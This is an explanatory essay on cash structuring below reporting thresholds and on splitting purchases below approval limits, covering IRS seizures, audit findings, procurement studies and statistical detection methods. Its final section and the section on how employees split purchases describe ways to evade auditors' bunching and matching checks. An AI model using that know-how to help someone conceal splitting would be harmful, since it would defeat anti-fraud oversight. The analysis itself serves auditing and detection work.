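The transactions above $10,000 should have made agents hesitate, since a person determined to avoid reports would be unlikely to make such transactions. But agents normally spoke to the owner only after seizing the money. The IRS explained that an owner who knew of the investigation might move the funds. The judges who approved the warrants therefore almost never heard the owner's explanation.

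In the later interviews, 141 of the 229 owners, or 62 percent, admitted both knowing that large cash transactions required some kind of form and keeping theirs below $10,000. The pattern was therefore useful evidence. But the other 88 owners did not make both admissions, even though investigators had picked these cases as promising. The share who are structuring is probably lower among all customers with similar deposits.

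Even those two admissions do not quite prove the offence. According to TIGTA, owners in 54 cases gave reasonable explanations for their transactions, such as limits in an insurance policy. A shopkeeper whose policy covers only $10,000 in cash on the way to the bank can know about CTRs, stay below $10,000 on purpose and still be innocent. In 43 of the 54 cases, the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanation. The auditors also accepted as reasonable some other owners' wish to avoid the "hassle" of filling out forms, although a person who keeps deposits small to avoid the form has the intent that the statute punishes.

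### Quick hits and the limits on seizure

One reason for the many seizures of legally earned money was a practice called "quick hits." According to TIGTA, the Justice Department had encouraged task forces to seize money quickly and settle with the owner, instead of spending longer on drug trafficking or money laundering cases. Local police also had a financial interest, because participating state and local agencies could receive up to 80 percent of the forfeited money.

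Owners had strong reasons to settle, because a court fight was expensive and they feared prosecution. In at least 37 cases the government appeared to have bargained over a promise not to prosecute. Only one owner in the sample of 301 took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Courts therefore almost never decided whether the pattern of deposits proved intent.

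The settlements also varied widely. A car dealer who denied structuring and said deposits below $10,000 were normal business practice lost all of the roughly $262,000 agents had seized. In another case from the same IRS field office, there was evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit. Agents seized $500,000 and gave back $450,000.

In October 2014, shortly before *The New York Times* reported on the seizures, the IRS announced that it would no longer seize legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. In March 2015 the Justice Department restricted its prosecutors too. According to Cronan, they may not move to seize structured funds before filing criminal charges unless there is probable cause to link the money to other unlawful activity. A U.S. attorney or the head of the department's money-laundering section can make an exception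 for a compelling law enforcement reason. IRS investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015.

Congress put the IRS limit into law on July 1, 2019, in section 5317 of title 31 of the U.S. Code. The IRS may now make a civil seizure for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another offence. It must make a good-faith effort to find the owners and notify them within 30 days. If an owner then asks for a hearing, the IRS must return the money unless a court finds, normally within another 30 days, probable cause for both the structuring and the link to other crime.

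The Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes* reports that structuring accounted for more than 25 percent of IRS seizures in 2012 and half a percent in 2019. Most of the drop must be due to the earlier change of policy, since the statute came only in mid-2019. Unlike a policy, though, the statutory limit cannot be dropped by a later commissioner. The limit binds only the IRS, and only in civil forfeiture. Prosecutors can still charge a person who structured honestly earned money, and after a conviction the court must order forfeiture of the property involved. TIGTA's sample included nine cases in which prosecutors had charged legal businesses, including pharmacies and water parks, and their owners without evidence of any other crime.

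Former owners could also ask for their money back. The IRS returned more than $9.9 million to 174 of them, according to the Institute for Justice. The Justice Department, which decided petitions in cases that had gone through court, was much stricter. Cronan reported that it granted 41 of 256 petitions, returning $1.9 million, and denied the rest, keeping $22.2 million. Some of the owners it refused had convictions for other crimes or had kept structuring after the seizure, but Cronan did not say how many had done nothing beyond the original structuring. The IRS asked owners to show that their money was legal and looked for evidence of other crimes, while the Justice Department had to presume that each forfeiture was valid, and an owner who had structured could ask only for leniency.

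### When a bank must report its suspicion

The task forces behind the seizures chose many of their cases by searching the reports that banks file. A bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions that total at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they are designed to evade a currency transaction report. This standard is far lower than proof of intent, and a bank can meet it without questioning the customer. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

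On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators said that banks don't have to file a SAR just because a customer makes a transaction, or a series of them, close to $10,000. They need some reason to suspect evasion. The agencies said this clarified the existing rules and did not change them. Banks may still use suitable software to monitor transactions.

The clarification could nevertheless reduce the number of reports. A bank probably risks more by missing a structurer than by reporting an innocent shop, so it has an incentive to file whenever deposits cluster near the threshold. The agencies also said that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file, and that it does not have to conduct a separate review after filing to see whether the activity has continued.

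A bank can often find better evidence of intent than the amounts. Some bank employees told investigators about customers who took back part of their cash, or canceled a transaction, when it would have required a report. The Ratzlafs did the same when they gave up buying two checks at one bank. A customer's business records can also help. Suppose a restaurant takes in $6,000 in cash on quiet days and $14,000 on Saturdays, but never deposits more than $9,900. The owner is holding some cash back, and the bank has a reason to ask why. If another restaurant takes in about $9,500 every day and deposits all of it, the amounts need no further explanation.

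## Splitting contracts, purchases and invoices below approval limits

An employee who splits a purchase usually wants to avoid a procedure, such as a manager's signature or a call for bids, whereas customers who structure cash deposits want to keep information from the government. Some employees split purchases to steer money to a friend, others because supplies are running out and a tender takes weeks. Organizations forbid splitting in either case because approval limits set how much of their money each employee may commit alone. Economists disagree about whether splitting also leads to worse purchases.

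### How employees split

An employee can split one requirement, or thing the organization needs, into several orders. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) staff in South Carolina needed $5,483 worth of lock-and-key sets when the limit for federal employees buying supplies by card was generally $3,000. They ordered $2,800 of keys and $2,683 of locks from the same vendor seven minutes apart, according to the Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Veterans Affairs employees misused government purchasing cards, IG finds*. Because keys and locks are different items, each order looked complete by itself.

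Splitting an invoice requires help from the supplier. Suppose an office manager may approve invoices of up to $5,000 and hires an electrician for a job costing $8,000. If the electrician sends two invoices for $4,000 each, the manager can approve both. The electrician has good reason to agree, since refusing may mean waiting longer for payment or competing with other firms for the job. A clerk who compares the invoices with the original order will notice the split only if that order covers the whole job.

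The manager could also give the wiring to one company and the light fittings to another with the same owner. The payment records would then show two suppliers, each paid less than $5,000, and a clerk would need to know who owns the companies to connect them.

Employees can also split a purchase across company cards. Three colleagues with limits of $5,000 each can pay for a $12,000 order by charging $4,000 to each card. Each statement shows one ordinary purchase, and if the three have different managers, no manager sees the full amount.

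### The rules for US government purchase cards

Federal employees use purchase cards mostly for micro-purchases, which they can make without seeking competing quotes if the price is reasonable. The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* gives the general threshold as $2,500 in 1994, $3,000 from 2006, $3,500 from 2015, $10,000 from 2020 and $15,000 since October 2025. The thresholds for construction ($2,000) and many services ($2,500) are lower and did not rise in 2025. An employee may therefore be able to buy $15,000 of office furniture by card but not pay $2,500 to have the office painted. Agencies also set a single-purchase limit for each cardholder, often well below the federal threshold.

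The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 13* (2026) bars buyers from splitting a requirement above the micro-purchase threshold into smaller purchases "merely to" avoid the rules for larger ones, so the buyer's purpose matters, as it does in structuring. The same ban applies at the simplified acquisition threshold, now $350,000, above which most contracts need a more formal competition.

Splitting a purchase has much milder consequences than structuring. Auditors usually classify a split purchase as an unauthorized commitment, meaning the employee had no authority to bind the government to it. The agency then has to decide whether to ratify the purchase (approve it after the fact).

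The government is now rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) reports that regulators published proposed rules in June and September 2026, with a last set still to come, and that agencies already use the new text under temporary authority. Under the rewritten Part 12 in *FAR Overhaul*, buyers still must not divide requirements merely to use a particular procedure. The Defense Acquisition University's guide, *Contracting Cone*, also lists a ban on splitting among the restrictions on micro-purchases.

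### What auditors find

The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) spent about $5.1 million in 11,153 card transactions in fiscal 2024. Its Office of Inspector General hired the accounting firm Sikich to examine them for the *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025). Sikich selected 49 high-risk transactions and checked the documents behind each.

Two of the 49 were halves of one split purchase. A cardholder with a $5,000 limit paid the same merchant $3,209.77 and $2,584.94, one minute apart, for a truck shipment from Los Angeles to a presidential library. The truck collected items at two locations, which could have innocently explained the two payments. But the merchant had invoiced them together and NARA had requested them on one form, so the auditors treated them as a single purchase of $5,794.71. They did not report that NARA had overpaid or that the cardholder had gained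 anything.

In 2019 NARA's inspector general recommended telling the managers who approve card statements to look for splits, but by August 2025 the agency had not done so. Sikich also found two purchases made by someone other than the cardholder. In one case, an employee had saved a colleague's card number in a personal account on a shopping website. An employee who saved several colleagues' cards this way could split an order across their limits.

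One split among 49 transactions is weak evidence of how common splitting was at NARA, because Sikich chose the transactions for their risk. The share in such a sample can be misleading, as an audit of the VA hospital in Dublin, Georgia, shows. VA OIG (2017), the department's inspector general, examined 130 purchases and found 23 splits and 14 purchases above the limit for services, a combined 28 percent. But it estimated that only about 100 of the hospital's 5,100 transactions, or 2 percent, were unauthorized.

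Splitting was far more common in the VA's New Jersey hospitals. After a criminal investigation into card abuse in their engineering department, VA OIG checked whether other departments were splitting purchases too. It reviewed 76 transactions and found splitting in 64 of them, by 19 cardholders in six departments. It estimated that there were about 4,750 split purchases in all, worth $8.9 million. With so many people involved, splitting had probably become a normal way to buy things.

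Many employees who split purchases do not realize they are breaking a rule. VA OIG's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards at Veterans Integrated Service Network* (2017) describes a regional hospital network whose contract for restroom supplies had expired. Staff kept buying the supplies from the same vendor by card, in 18 split purchases worth about $73,000. VA OIG found that the cardholders did not clearly understand what a split purchase was and that their managers had not questioned purchases that recurred every year.

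In another case, the cause was confusion about which threshold applied. Staff in St. Louis thought painting and repairs counted as services, with a $2,500 limit, when they were legally construction, with a $2,000 limit. They made 178 split purchases worth about $425,000, according to VA OIG's *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018).

Computer searches produce much larger numbers. FEDweek reported that an inspector general identified about 226,000 potential split purchases, worth more than $560 million in total, by matching details such as dates, merchants and card numbers. The purchases averaged about $2,500, while the threshold was $10,000, so many may have been single pieces of larger purchases, or ordinary repeat orders that would have stayed under the threshold anyway.

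Official statistics, by contrast, probably understate the practice. Agencies report card violations to the White House budget office twice a year, but they can leave out breaches of procedure that caused no confirmed fraud or loss, such as a purchase split only to save time.

Poor records also make splits harder to confirm. In South Carolina, 33 of the 139 transactions that auditors sampled had no documents to show that the goods were reasonably priced, had arrived and were for official use. At the local level, the Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) found several instances of employees splitting transactions to get around their card limits.

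### Evidence of favoritism

Auditors can show that a buyer broke a rule, but they seldom know what the purchase would have cost otherwise. Economists try to estimate this from large sets of public contracts. They look for contracts bunched just below a threshold and compare their outcomes with those of similar contracts.

A Czech reform let public bodies choose which firms could compete for contracts below new thresholds. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then bunched just below the thresholds, more so in construction and services than in goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability tripled that the winner was an anonymous firm, which can hide its owners.

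A firm may have innocent reasons to hide its owners, but hidden ownership would also help an official who wanted to award a contract to a relative or to a business the official partly owned. The timing strengthens the suspicion, since the bunching appeared when buyers gained the power to choose the bidders.

Researchers found that after a reform lowered the threshold for awarding contracts without competition, buyers kept their freedom to choose a supplier mainly by splitting contracts. The split contracts were more likely to go to sellers with signs of favoritism, and manipulation was more common among less transparent buyers. The researchers looked for evidence that buyers split contracts to get better quality and found none. The split contracts performed slightly worse after the award.

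### Evidence that avoiding the rules can help

Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022), in *Procurement with Manipulation*, reached a more favorable conclusion about Italy. They studied public works contracts that about 10,000 public bodies awarded from 2000 to 2005. Below thresholds of €200,000 and €300,000, officials could more easily restrict an auction to invited firms. Above €300,000, they could do so only in extreme conditions, such as a disaster, and had to justify the decision to the anti-corruption authority.

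An engineer employed by the public body estimated the value of each project from a list of standard costs, and this estimate determined which rules applied. The estimates bunched below both thresholds in bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority, but not in municipalities and provinces, which have elected leaders. The researchers suggest that elected officials have more to fear from a scandal over broken rules, and that voters may not notice later delays.

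The manipulated projects attracted fewer bidders but took less time, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. The winning firms were financially safer and more likely to have won before. In 2006 the government moved the thresholds, which reduced the manipulation and the use of invited auctions. Results got worse, especially in the appointed bodies, which supports the view that their officials had been using the extra freedom well.

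Manipulation had mixed effects on price, which firms bid as a percentage discount on the estimated value. In a summary on VoxEU, a site for economic research, the researchers wrote that better performance may have come with higher procurement costs. They also said that their findings fit both a model in which officials take bribes and one in which they do not. An official could be paid to choose a firm that then does good work.

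Carril asked whether the stricter rules themselves improve results, using US federal contracts from fiscal years 2006 to 2016. Above the simplified acquisition threshold, an official must write an evaluation plan, have a team score the proposals and negotiate with the best-placed firms, while below it the official can rely on informal quotes. The government raised the threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal 2011, so contracts between those amounts moved from the strict rules to the lighter ones.

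These contracts then performed better. Average cost overruns fell by about $2,800, or 32 percent, and delays by 5.7 days, or 7 percent. Officials also modified the contracts less often. The overall improvement was small, at about 0.03 standard deviations on an index of five measures. The index mostly measures whether a contract stayed on time and on budget, so poor work delivered on time can still score well. Carril therefore checked the index against official ratings of 390 federal IT projects and found that better-rated projects also tended to score better on it.

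Carril argues that splitting explains little of the bunching in these contracts. The bunching looked almost the same among offices that had bought from a given firm, or bought a given product, only once that year. An office could still have passed both tests by dividing a job between different firms and product types. But Carril also compared offices with much bunching to offices with little. If splitting had been common, the offices with much bunching should have signed fewer contracts under the higher threshold, because they would have had less need to split. Instead, the number of contracts around the threshold rose.

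Across all offices, the higher threshold led to about 4,000 more contracts a year and more than $500 million in extra spending. This fits Carril's finding that the stricter rules had held purchases back, but the extra spending is a benefit only if those purchases were worth making.

In a study of Colombia that separates splitting from shaving, Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm. Colombian agencies face different thresholds depending on their annual budgets. In 2019, an agency with a budget slightly below $30.84 million had a threshold of $7,112, while one with a budget slightly above that had a threshold of about $11,400. The researchers compared agencies on either side of such budget lines. Contracts bunched at the lower threshold only among the agencies to which it applied, so the threshold very probably caused the bunching.

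At this lower threshold, where shaving was the main method, manipulation had no clear effect on the number of bidders, the share of repeat winners or the time taken. Manipulation was almost twice as common in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third, so many officials may simply have been trying to spend their budgets before the year ended.

Ivars and Olave Cruz also searched for splits by looking for contracts of the same type and similar size and length that one agency had offered within seven days. Agencies subject to the upper threshold had fewer detected splits just below it than the comparison agencies did, although the researchers suspect that splitting was the main way of avoiding that threshold. They think their search overlooked many splits, because many more contracts were missing above the threshold than were in surplus below it. But canceled purchases would leave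 the same gap, and the researchers say that some buyers give up when they cannot get below the threshold.

### Why the findings differ

| Setting | What buyers gained below the threshold | Main method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech reform | Choice of who could bid | Not separated | More awards to anonymous firms |
| Reform lowering the threshold for awards without competition | Free choice of supplier | Splitting | More signs of favoritism, slightly worse performance |
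| Italian public works | Easier use of invited auctions | Not separated | Faster work, smaller overruns, more repeat winners |
| US federal contracts | Informal quotes | Smaller or abandoned purchases | Slightly better performance under lighter rules |
| Colombia, lower threshold | A simpler auction | Shaving | Little or no effect |

Most of the favorable results are not about splitting. Carril found little sign of it, the Italian study did not separate it from other ways of lowering a contract's value, and the Colombian results come from a threshold where shaving was more common. The one study in which splitting was the main method found favoritism and slightly worse performance. Shaving may do less harm because the buyer still makes one purchase and has to fit it under the threshold, which can save money. A buyer who splits can spend the full amount and may lose a bulk discount.

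In a model by Ivars and Olave Cruz, splitting helps the public when the threshold is low and hurts it when the threshold is high, while shaving always helps. But the model assumes that buyers are honest and cannot choose the supplier, so it leaves out the main danger that the Czech study points to.

Differences in how freely buyers could choose suppliers could explain much of the disagreement. Colombian buyers had to hold an auction both above and below the threshold, so an official who manipulated a contract still could not simply hand it to a friend. Czech and Italian buyers gained more control over who could compete, and in both countries the winners changed. But similar control seems to have led to different results, so the rules cannot be the whole explanation.

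The findings differ partly because of what the researchers could measure. Coviello and colleagues point out that the Czech data contained nothing on delays or overruns. The Italian data included these, but the study did not test whether winners had hidden owners. A firm with a hidden owner can finish a road on time, so both findings could be true of the same contract. Repeat wins are also ambiguous, since an official might keep choosing a firm because it is reliable or because it pays bribes.

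Coviello and colleagues put more weight on institutions. They cite cross-country research finding that the effects of rules and discretion depend heavily on the surrounding institutions. Italy combined unusually strict rules with extensive monitoring, so officials may have had much to gain from avoiding the rules and less opportunity to steal. This explanation is plausible, but comparing a handful of countries cannot settle the question because they differ in many other ways. The contrast between appointed and elected bodies is more informative because both worked under the same national law.

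Carril's result also addresses a different question from the others, because it compares contracts under strict and light rules, and most of the buyers involved had broken no rule. If the strict procedure causes delays and overruns, that is a reason to raise the threshold for everyone, but it does not show that the officials who would break the rule are the ones who would use the extra freedom well.

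Carril used a model to estimate that the best threshold for the government was $345,000. The actual threshold has been $350,000 since October 2025, but prices have risen considerably since the years Carril studied, so the model would probably produce a higher figure today. The estimate also depends on the finding that officials who shared their agency's goals handled more than 82 percent of transactions. Carril inferred this share from contracts performing worse under stricter rules, and did not observe the officials' honesty directly.

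### What a split purchase proves

None of these studies covers small card purchases like those at NARA and the VA. A split purchase there is good evidence that an employee exceeded their authority, but an auditor needs more evidence to show that the organization lost money. The price of a single larger order would help, as would knowing whether the same supplier keeps winning without competition. The truck shipment at NARA probably met a real need at an ordinary price. In New Jersey, thousands of purchases had escaped competition, so nobody could be sure that the prices were fair.

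The remedy depends on why people split transactions. If many employees keep splitting the same routine purchase, as with the restroom supplies, a standing contract may work better than more training. If one manager keeps splitting work in favor of one firm, the organization should find out who owns the firm. Tolerating harmless splits would make the harmful ones harder to notice, because a manager who sees split purchases every week has little reason to question another.

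Raising the threshold makes many harmless splits unnecessary. Under the current limit of $15,000, if the card's own limit allowed it, the staff in South Carolina could buy their locks and keys in a single payment, but an employee could also give a friend a $12,000 order without splitting it.

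## Finding splits in the records

Each piece of a split transaction looks like a complete transaction in the records, so an auditor who checks entries one at a time will usually pass it. Auditors and economists therefore look at many transactions together. They can count how many fall just below a threshold, search for pieces of the same transaction, or draw a sample in which every dollar has the same chance of selection.

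### Counting the surplus below the threshold

Suppose a company requires a second signature on purchases above $10,000. An auditor sorts a year's purchases into bands $500 wide, excludes the bands next to the threshold and fits a smooth curve to the number of purchases in each remaining band. The curve estimates how many purchases the excluded bands would have held without the threshold.

| Size of purchase | Expected from the curve | Observed |
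|---|---|---|
| $8,500 to $9,000 | 130 | 133 |
| $9,000 to $9,500 | 125 | 122 |
| $9,500 to $10,000 | 120 | 180 |
| $10,000 to $10,500 | 115 | 60 |
| $10,500 to $11,000 | 110 | 108 |

The band just below the threshold holds 180 purchases instead of the expected 120. Chance typically moves a count of 120 by about 11 in either direction, so it is very unlikely to explain the excess of 60. But the auditor cannot tell from these figures which 60 purchases are in excess, and a purchase picked at random from the 180 has only a one-in-three chance of being one of them. The auditor also cannot tell how many purchases were split. The extra 60 could come from 30 large purchases cut in half, or from 60 purchases that buyers reduced slightly to stay below the threshold. Here 55 purchases are missing just above the threshold, so such reductions could explain nearly all of the excess.

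Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used this method in Colombia, where thresholds differ between public bodies. They expressed each purchase as a percentage of the buyer's own threshold that year and counted purchases in bands one percentage point wide. They left out the bands from 95 to 104 percent, fitted a curve to the others between 50 and 150 percent, and extended it across the gap. In the five bands just below the small-purchase threshold, they found 49,631 more purchases than the curve predicted, or 86 percent of all purchases in those bands. The excess depends somewhat on the choice of curve and excluded range, varying from 42,447 to 58,917 across the 80 combinations they tried.

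Round numbers can produce a false surplus. Colombian buyers like to budget in whole millions of pesos, and an American supplier may quote $9,900 without thinking about any threshold. Colombia is an unusually good place to check for this because its thresholds follow the minimum wage and change every January. For the smallest public bodies, the small-purchase threshold rose from 36.4 million pesos in 2024 to 39.9 million in 2025. The surplus moved with the threshold each year, while the clusters at round numbers stayed where they were. The researchers found no surplus at the previous year's threshold.

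They also ran the method on purchases that the threshold did not affect. Consulting contracts, which go through the same procedure whatever their value, showed no surplus below the tender threshold. Other exempt purchases showed a small surplus, mostly at the exact amount of the threshold, apparently because officials use that figure as a convenient budget. The researchers conclude that this habit accounts for at most about a tenth of the main surplus. They also replaced the curve with purchases by bodies that had higher thresholds, at the same peso values in the same year. For the two groups of bodies where they could do this, the estimated surplus was about a fifth larger than with the curve.

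Investigators can also use such counts to decide where to look. In Colombia, the surplus was larger among local governments with elected leaders than among national agencies with appointed ones, the opposite of what Coviello and colleagues found in Italy. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that Colombian mayors and governors have less to fear from voters because they cannot stand for immediate re-election.

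*Recurrent losers* (2026), a study of public contracts in the Philippines, combined the count with a second warning sign, firms that repeatedly lost to the same winner. Such firms may have submitted sham bids to make a contest look real. In one recent congressional term, 22 percent of the contracts exposed to such pairs of firms had budgets just below an approval threshold, compared with 10 percent in markets without them. Some budgets also clustered at amounts where no threshold existed, so a cluster alone would have been weak evidence of splitting.

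### The density test

A related test checks only whether the number of transactions jumps at the threshold. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, explained the idea with the example of a doctor who plans to give a drug to patients in waiting room A and a placebo to those in waiting room B. If the patients find out, room A will become crowded. The test checks for similar crowding on one side of a cutoff.

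The analyst sorts the transactions into very narrow bands, none of which straddles the threshold, then fits one smooth curve to the bands below the threshold and another to those above, giving most weight to the bands nearest the threshold. If nobody has adjusted their transactions, the two curves should be about the same height at the threshold. The test divides the difference between the logarithms of these two heights by its margin of error.

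In the example above, the curves would reach the threshold at roughly 180 and 60. Without manipulation, a purchase very close to the threshold should be about as likely to fall below it as above it, like a coin toss. Counts of 180 and 60 would practically never occur by chance. A small office with nine purchases just below the threshold and three just above has the same ratio, but 12 coin tosses come out at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time.

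McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives and on House votes on bills. In the elections, the distribution of the Democratic vote share showed no jump at 50 percent, as one would expect when no candidate can control the exact result. Votes on bills, where members can make deals and then see how their colleagues voted, showed a large jump at the number needed to pass.

The test can miss manipulation if people move in both directions across the threshold. McCrary imagines teachers who push some pupils' marks above a pass mark and an equal number below it, leaving no jump. This is a small worry in purchasing, since few buyers want a stricter procedure. A more serious limit is that a jump does not show what caused it, as *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) notes of tests of this type generally.

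Passing a density test proves little when there are few transactions. Fitzgerald re-examined density tests in research that relies on cutoffs and found that, in more than 44 percent of cases, the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50 percent. Bunching estimates have a similar weakness. According to *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026), a standard method for calculating the margin of error gives zero whenever nobody bunches, so an analyst with hardly any data would appear certain.

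### Bunching in European Union contracts

The economist B. K. O. Tas applied a newer version of the density test to individual public bodies, using a European Union database of more than two million contracts. Of the bodies with enough contracts near a threshold to test, 10 to 13 percent had a high probability of bunching. These bodies were less likely to use competitive procedures, and their contracts went more often to local firms and repeat winners.

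This is good evidence that bunching is more common than chance would produce. But a test at the usual 5 percent level flags about 50 of every 1,000 honest bodies, so up to about 50 of the 100 to 130 flagged per 1,000 could be false alarms. A flagged body may also have lowered its estimates to stay under the threshold without splitting anything. A flag is a reason for an investigator to examine a body's files, but it does not show that any particular contract was improper.

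Sanchez-Graells, a lawyer, raised a more basic objection in *Further thoughts on data and policy indicators a-propos two recent papers*, a response to a 2019 draft of Tas's study. Public bodies do not have to publish contracts below the EU thresholds in this database, and those avoiding the rules have good reason not to, so most offenders would be missing from it. Some countries also apply much the same rules below the thresholds, so a buyer there gains little by staying under them.

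Missing contracts should usually lower the number recorded below the threshold, which would hide bunching rather than create it. The bodies that still showed a surplus therefore deserve attention. But because contracts are missing, the 10 to 13 percent is not a reliable estimate of the share of all European public bodies that manipulate contracts. The draft's estimate that bunching bodies paid 18 to 28 percent more for contracts below the thresholds is also doubtful, because the contracts that reached the database are probably unusual.

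### Matching pieces that belong together

To find particular splits, an auditor has to search for transactions that have the same buyer, supplier and type of item and fall close together in time, and then add them up. IACRC, an anti-corruption resource center, tells investigators to be suspicious if one company receives several contracts for $49,000 where the limit for awards without competition is $50,000. It also warns about small firms that win many such contracts for unrelated goods, because they may be shell companies that an official controls.

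Several US inspectors general used software to screen card purchases. It flagged purchases by the same cardholder from the same vendor on the same day if they totaled more than $3,500, the general threshold at the time. SSA OIG's *Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency Purchase Card Project* (2018) reports that the software applied this rule and eight others, covering matters such as weekend purchases and sales tax, to 38,468 Social Security Administration transactions and marked about 8,500 as high-risk.

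The auditors examined 46 of these and found four possible splits, three of which the agency confirmed. One cardholder had paid for interpreters in seven transactions totaling $11,590, and two others had divided orders for office chairs. Someone had to read the documents to see that the fourth case, four payments to a landlord, involved money from the wrong year's budget rather than a split.

Researchers can add conditions to the matching rule. In their seven-day search, Ivars and Olave Cruz also required the pieces to be within 30 percent of each other in value. They call this method "naive" because an official can avoid detection by making the pieces unequal or ordering them at different times of year.

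### Base rates and the choice of interval

A longer interval catches more splits but also more ordinary repeat orders. The number of matches that are real splits depends on the base rate, which is the share of purchases that people split.

Suppose an office has 10,000 purchasing needs in a year and splits 100 of them. Half of the splitters order all the pieces on one day, 80 percent within a week and 95 percent within 45 days. Ordinary orders from the same supplier arrive at random, 60 days apart on average, and a fifth of the innocent pairs add up to more than the threshold. The chance that another order follows an innocent purchase within w days is 1 − exp(−w/60), which is 11 percent for seven days. Since only a fifth of these pairs exceed the threshold, a seven-day window produces about 218 false alarms among the 9,900 innocent purchases.

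| Interval | Splits found (of 100) | False alarms | Share of matches that are splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 33 | 60% |
| 7 days | 80 | 218 | 27% |
| 45 days | 95 | 1,045 | 8% |

Extending the rule from one week to 45 days finds 15 more splits but also produces 827 more false alarms. If the office had split 10 purchases instead of 100, the seven-day rule would find eight splits among about 228 matches, or 3.5 percent. An auditor would have to read nearly 30 files for each split found.

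Splits often make up a small share of transactions. For USDA OIG's *Government Purchase Card* (2024), auditors at the US Department of Agriculture drew 200 card transactions at random from 428,645. Four of them, or 2 percent, belonged to a possible split. That rate is probably too high for the department as a whole, because the auditors deliberately oversampled larger purchases. If all four came from the group above $2,500, the estimate for all transactions falls to about 0.4 percent. At the VA's New Jersey hospitals, by contrast, splitting was so common that a wide interval would have wasted little of the auditors' time.

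False alarms matter because somebody has to check each match. Prince George's County Council's *Purchasing Card Program* (2025), an audit in Maryland, reviewed 13 of 123 possible splits from one year. An office that can check so few may do better with a short interval and a few strong matches, though this will miss people who space their purchases further apart.

Analysts can also estimate the false alarms by running the same search on purchases far from the threshold, where nobody has a reason to split. In the 45-day search by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, about 2.6 percent of purchases just below the threshold had a match from the same supplier, compared with 2 percent of purchases far from it. Roughly three-quarters of the matches just below the threshold were therefore probably ordinary repeat orders.

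### Sampling by the dollar

Auditors who cannot check every transaction usually take a sample. If they choose transactions at random, a $45,000 payment is no more likely to come up than a $45 one. Monetary unit sampling, explained in *Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks* (2020), draws individual dollars instead, and the auditor inspects the whole transaction that contains each drawn dollar. A $9,000 payment is therefore nine times as likely to come up as a $1,000 one. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), which borrows the idea for checking vote counts, describes this kind of sampling as common in financial auditing.

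Its advantage against splitting is that the pieces contain the same dollars as the whole. Suppose the auditor draws one dollar in every J, independently and at random. The chance of missing any given dollar is 1 − 1/J, so the chance of missing all V dollars of a purchase is (1 − 1/J) multiplied by itself V times, which is very close to exp(−V/J). The chance of hitting the purchase at least once is therefore

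1 − exp(−V/J).

If the payments total $45,000 and one dollar in 50,000 is sampled, V/J is 0.9 and the chance of sampling at least one of those dollars is about 59 percent. The chance is the same whether the buyer makes one payment, five payments of $9,000 or 45 payments of $1,000. At that rate, a company that spends $10 million a year would have to inspect about 200 sampled dollars. To raise the chance to 95 percent, it would have to sample one dollar in about 15,000, or about 670 in all.

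Many auditors instead start at a random dollar and select every 50,000th dollar after it. Splitting does help a little against this method. A single $45,000 payment has a 90 percent chance of being selected, while five $9,000 payments scattered through the accounts have about a 63 percent chance that at least one is selected.

An auditor who samples a payment from a split purchase must still recognize that it is part of a larger one. With independent draws, the chance of selecting exactly one of the five $9,000 payments is 40 percent, and the chance of selecting two or more is only 19 percent. An auditor who has just one sees a $9,000 invoice for goods that arrived, with the single signature required for that amount.

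Monetary unit sampling was also designed mainly to find amounts that are wrong, such as a $5,000 invoice that the accounts show as $9,000. The amounts in a split purchase are usually correct, so comparing the invoice with the accounts usually won't reveal the split. To find it, the auditor has to look up what else the same buyer ordered from that supplier in the surrounding weeks. The Agriculture Department's auditors did this with their sample, which also favored larger purchases. They started from four transactions of at most $10,000 each and found related purchases that brought the total to more than $63,000.

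Auditors can also give suspicious transactions a better chance of selection. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) shows mathematically that each transaction's chance of selection should ideally be proportional to its value multiplied by the fraction of it that is wrong. Auditors don't know that fraction in advance, but they can use a good estimate. Without one, sampling in proportion to value alone protects best against the worst case. To look for splits, an auditor might give extra weight to purchases that have a match within a week. This would find more of the obvious splits but fewer of those made by people who know the rule.

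### How an informed splitter avoids detection

A buyer who knows about bunching can keep payments well below the threshold. Five payments of $9,000, for example, fall outside the band from $9,500 to $10,000. If enough people chose $9,000, a new cluster would appear there, so a careful buyer varies the amounts. Sixty extra purchases spread evenly over ten bands add only six to each, which is well within the normal variation. The curve fitted to those bands also rises slightly, which hides part of the increase.

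This requires the buyer to make more payments. If the amounts vary around an average of $6,000, a $45,000 purchase takes eight payments instead of five. At the $40 per extra payment assumed earlier, splitting then costs $280 instead of $160. The increase will deter someone who only wants to avoid a form, but not someone who expects a large bribe.

A buyer can defeat a matching rule by waiting long enough between purchases. Under a 45-day rule, splitting a purchase into five pieces requires four gaps of at least 46 days, or about six months in all. Even two pieces require a delay of more than six weeks. In Colombia, the full auction takes only about five weeks longer than the procedure below it, so a buyer who wants to save time would do better to hold the auction. Auditors can make waiting less reliable by keeping the interval secret or changing it from year to year.

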